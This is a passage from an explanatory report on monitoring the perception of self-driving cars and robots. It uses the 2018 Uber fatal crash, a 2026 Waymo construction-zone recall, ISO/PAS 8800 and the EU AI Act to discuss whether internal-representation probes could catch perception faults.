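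The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation, but changed its classification of her several times. Each change reset her tracking history, according to the newsletter article *Blind Spot*, so the system didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the NTSB as saying the system was "unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object".

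At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary obstacle. It detected the emergency only at 1.2 seconds. Uber's developers had disabled automatic emergency braking and steering because these had behaved erratically. The car alerted its operator about a second later, just before impact. Fortune (2019) reported that the operator had been watching a video.

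A monitor for missed objects would probably not have raised an alarm, since the system had registered an object. A probe for "something is there" would have given the right answer, but that wouldn't have helped either. A monitor that checked whether an object keeps its motion history when its label changes could have raised an alarm at the first reset, seconds before the impact. But an alarm that only alerted the operator might have achieved nothing.

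The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The documented sequence of events includes the classification errors, but the NTSB did not name perception as the probable cause. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, or about 70 metres away at 40 miles per hour.

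### Waymo's 2026 construction-zone recall

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one car did this near Phoenix on April 11, five more did on April 19, and on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that cars failed to recognise signs announcing closed ramps.

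NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem only partly to perception. It gives the cause as wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", and an amended version from July keeps the "and/or". The wrong priority is a planning error. Failing to recognise the zone could be a perception error, but a car might also detect every cone and still not conclude that the lane is closed.

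A readout could help settle this kind of question. Waymo's engineers would need a tested probe for "closed lane", as a cone probe alone wouldn't be enough. If they had one and recorded its score, a high score when the car entered the lane would point towards a planning fault and a low one towards a perception fault.

Waymo first restricted its cars' freeway driving, as Insurance Journal reports. On June 16, it began updating the software to recognise and avoid entering construction zones, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

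### Standards, law and current use

No general rule yet requires robot makers to monitor a network's internal representations. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers safety measures during both development and operation, but leaves the choice of monitoring method to the developer.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. People must be able to watch these systems for malfunctions and bring them to a safe stop. Providers must also collect data on how their systems perform after sale. The Act doesn't require any particular readout, and a monitor that examines only outputs could help meet these requirements.

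The Act's original timetable applies these requirements from August 2027 to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028. Neither date has arrived, so these robot makers don't have to comply yet. Most of the requirements don't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle legislation. The aviation guidance that lists a network's "situation representation" as something to monitor is more specific than either document.

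The studies of object readouts discussed so far used simulators, recorded data or laboratory robots, and none documents a commercially deployed robot that relies on such a readout. Some companies may use one without disclosing it, since they seldom publish the details of their safety software. A buyer who is told that a robot "monitors its own perception" should ask which readout it uses, what the robot does after an alarm, and how many false alarms it raises per hour of ordinary work.
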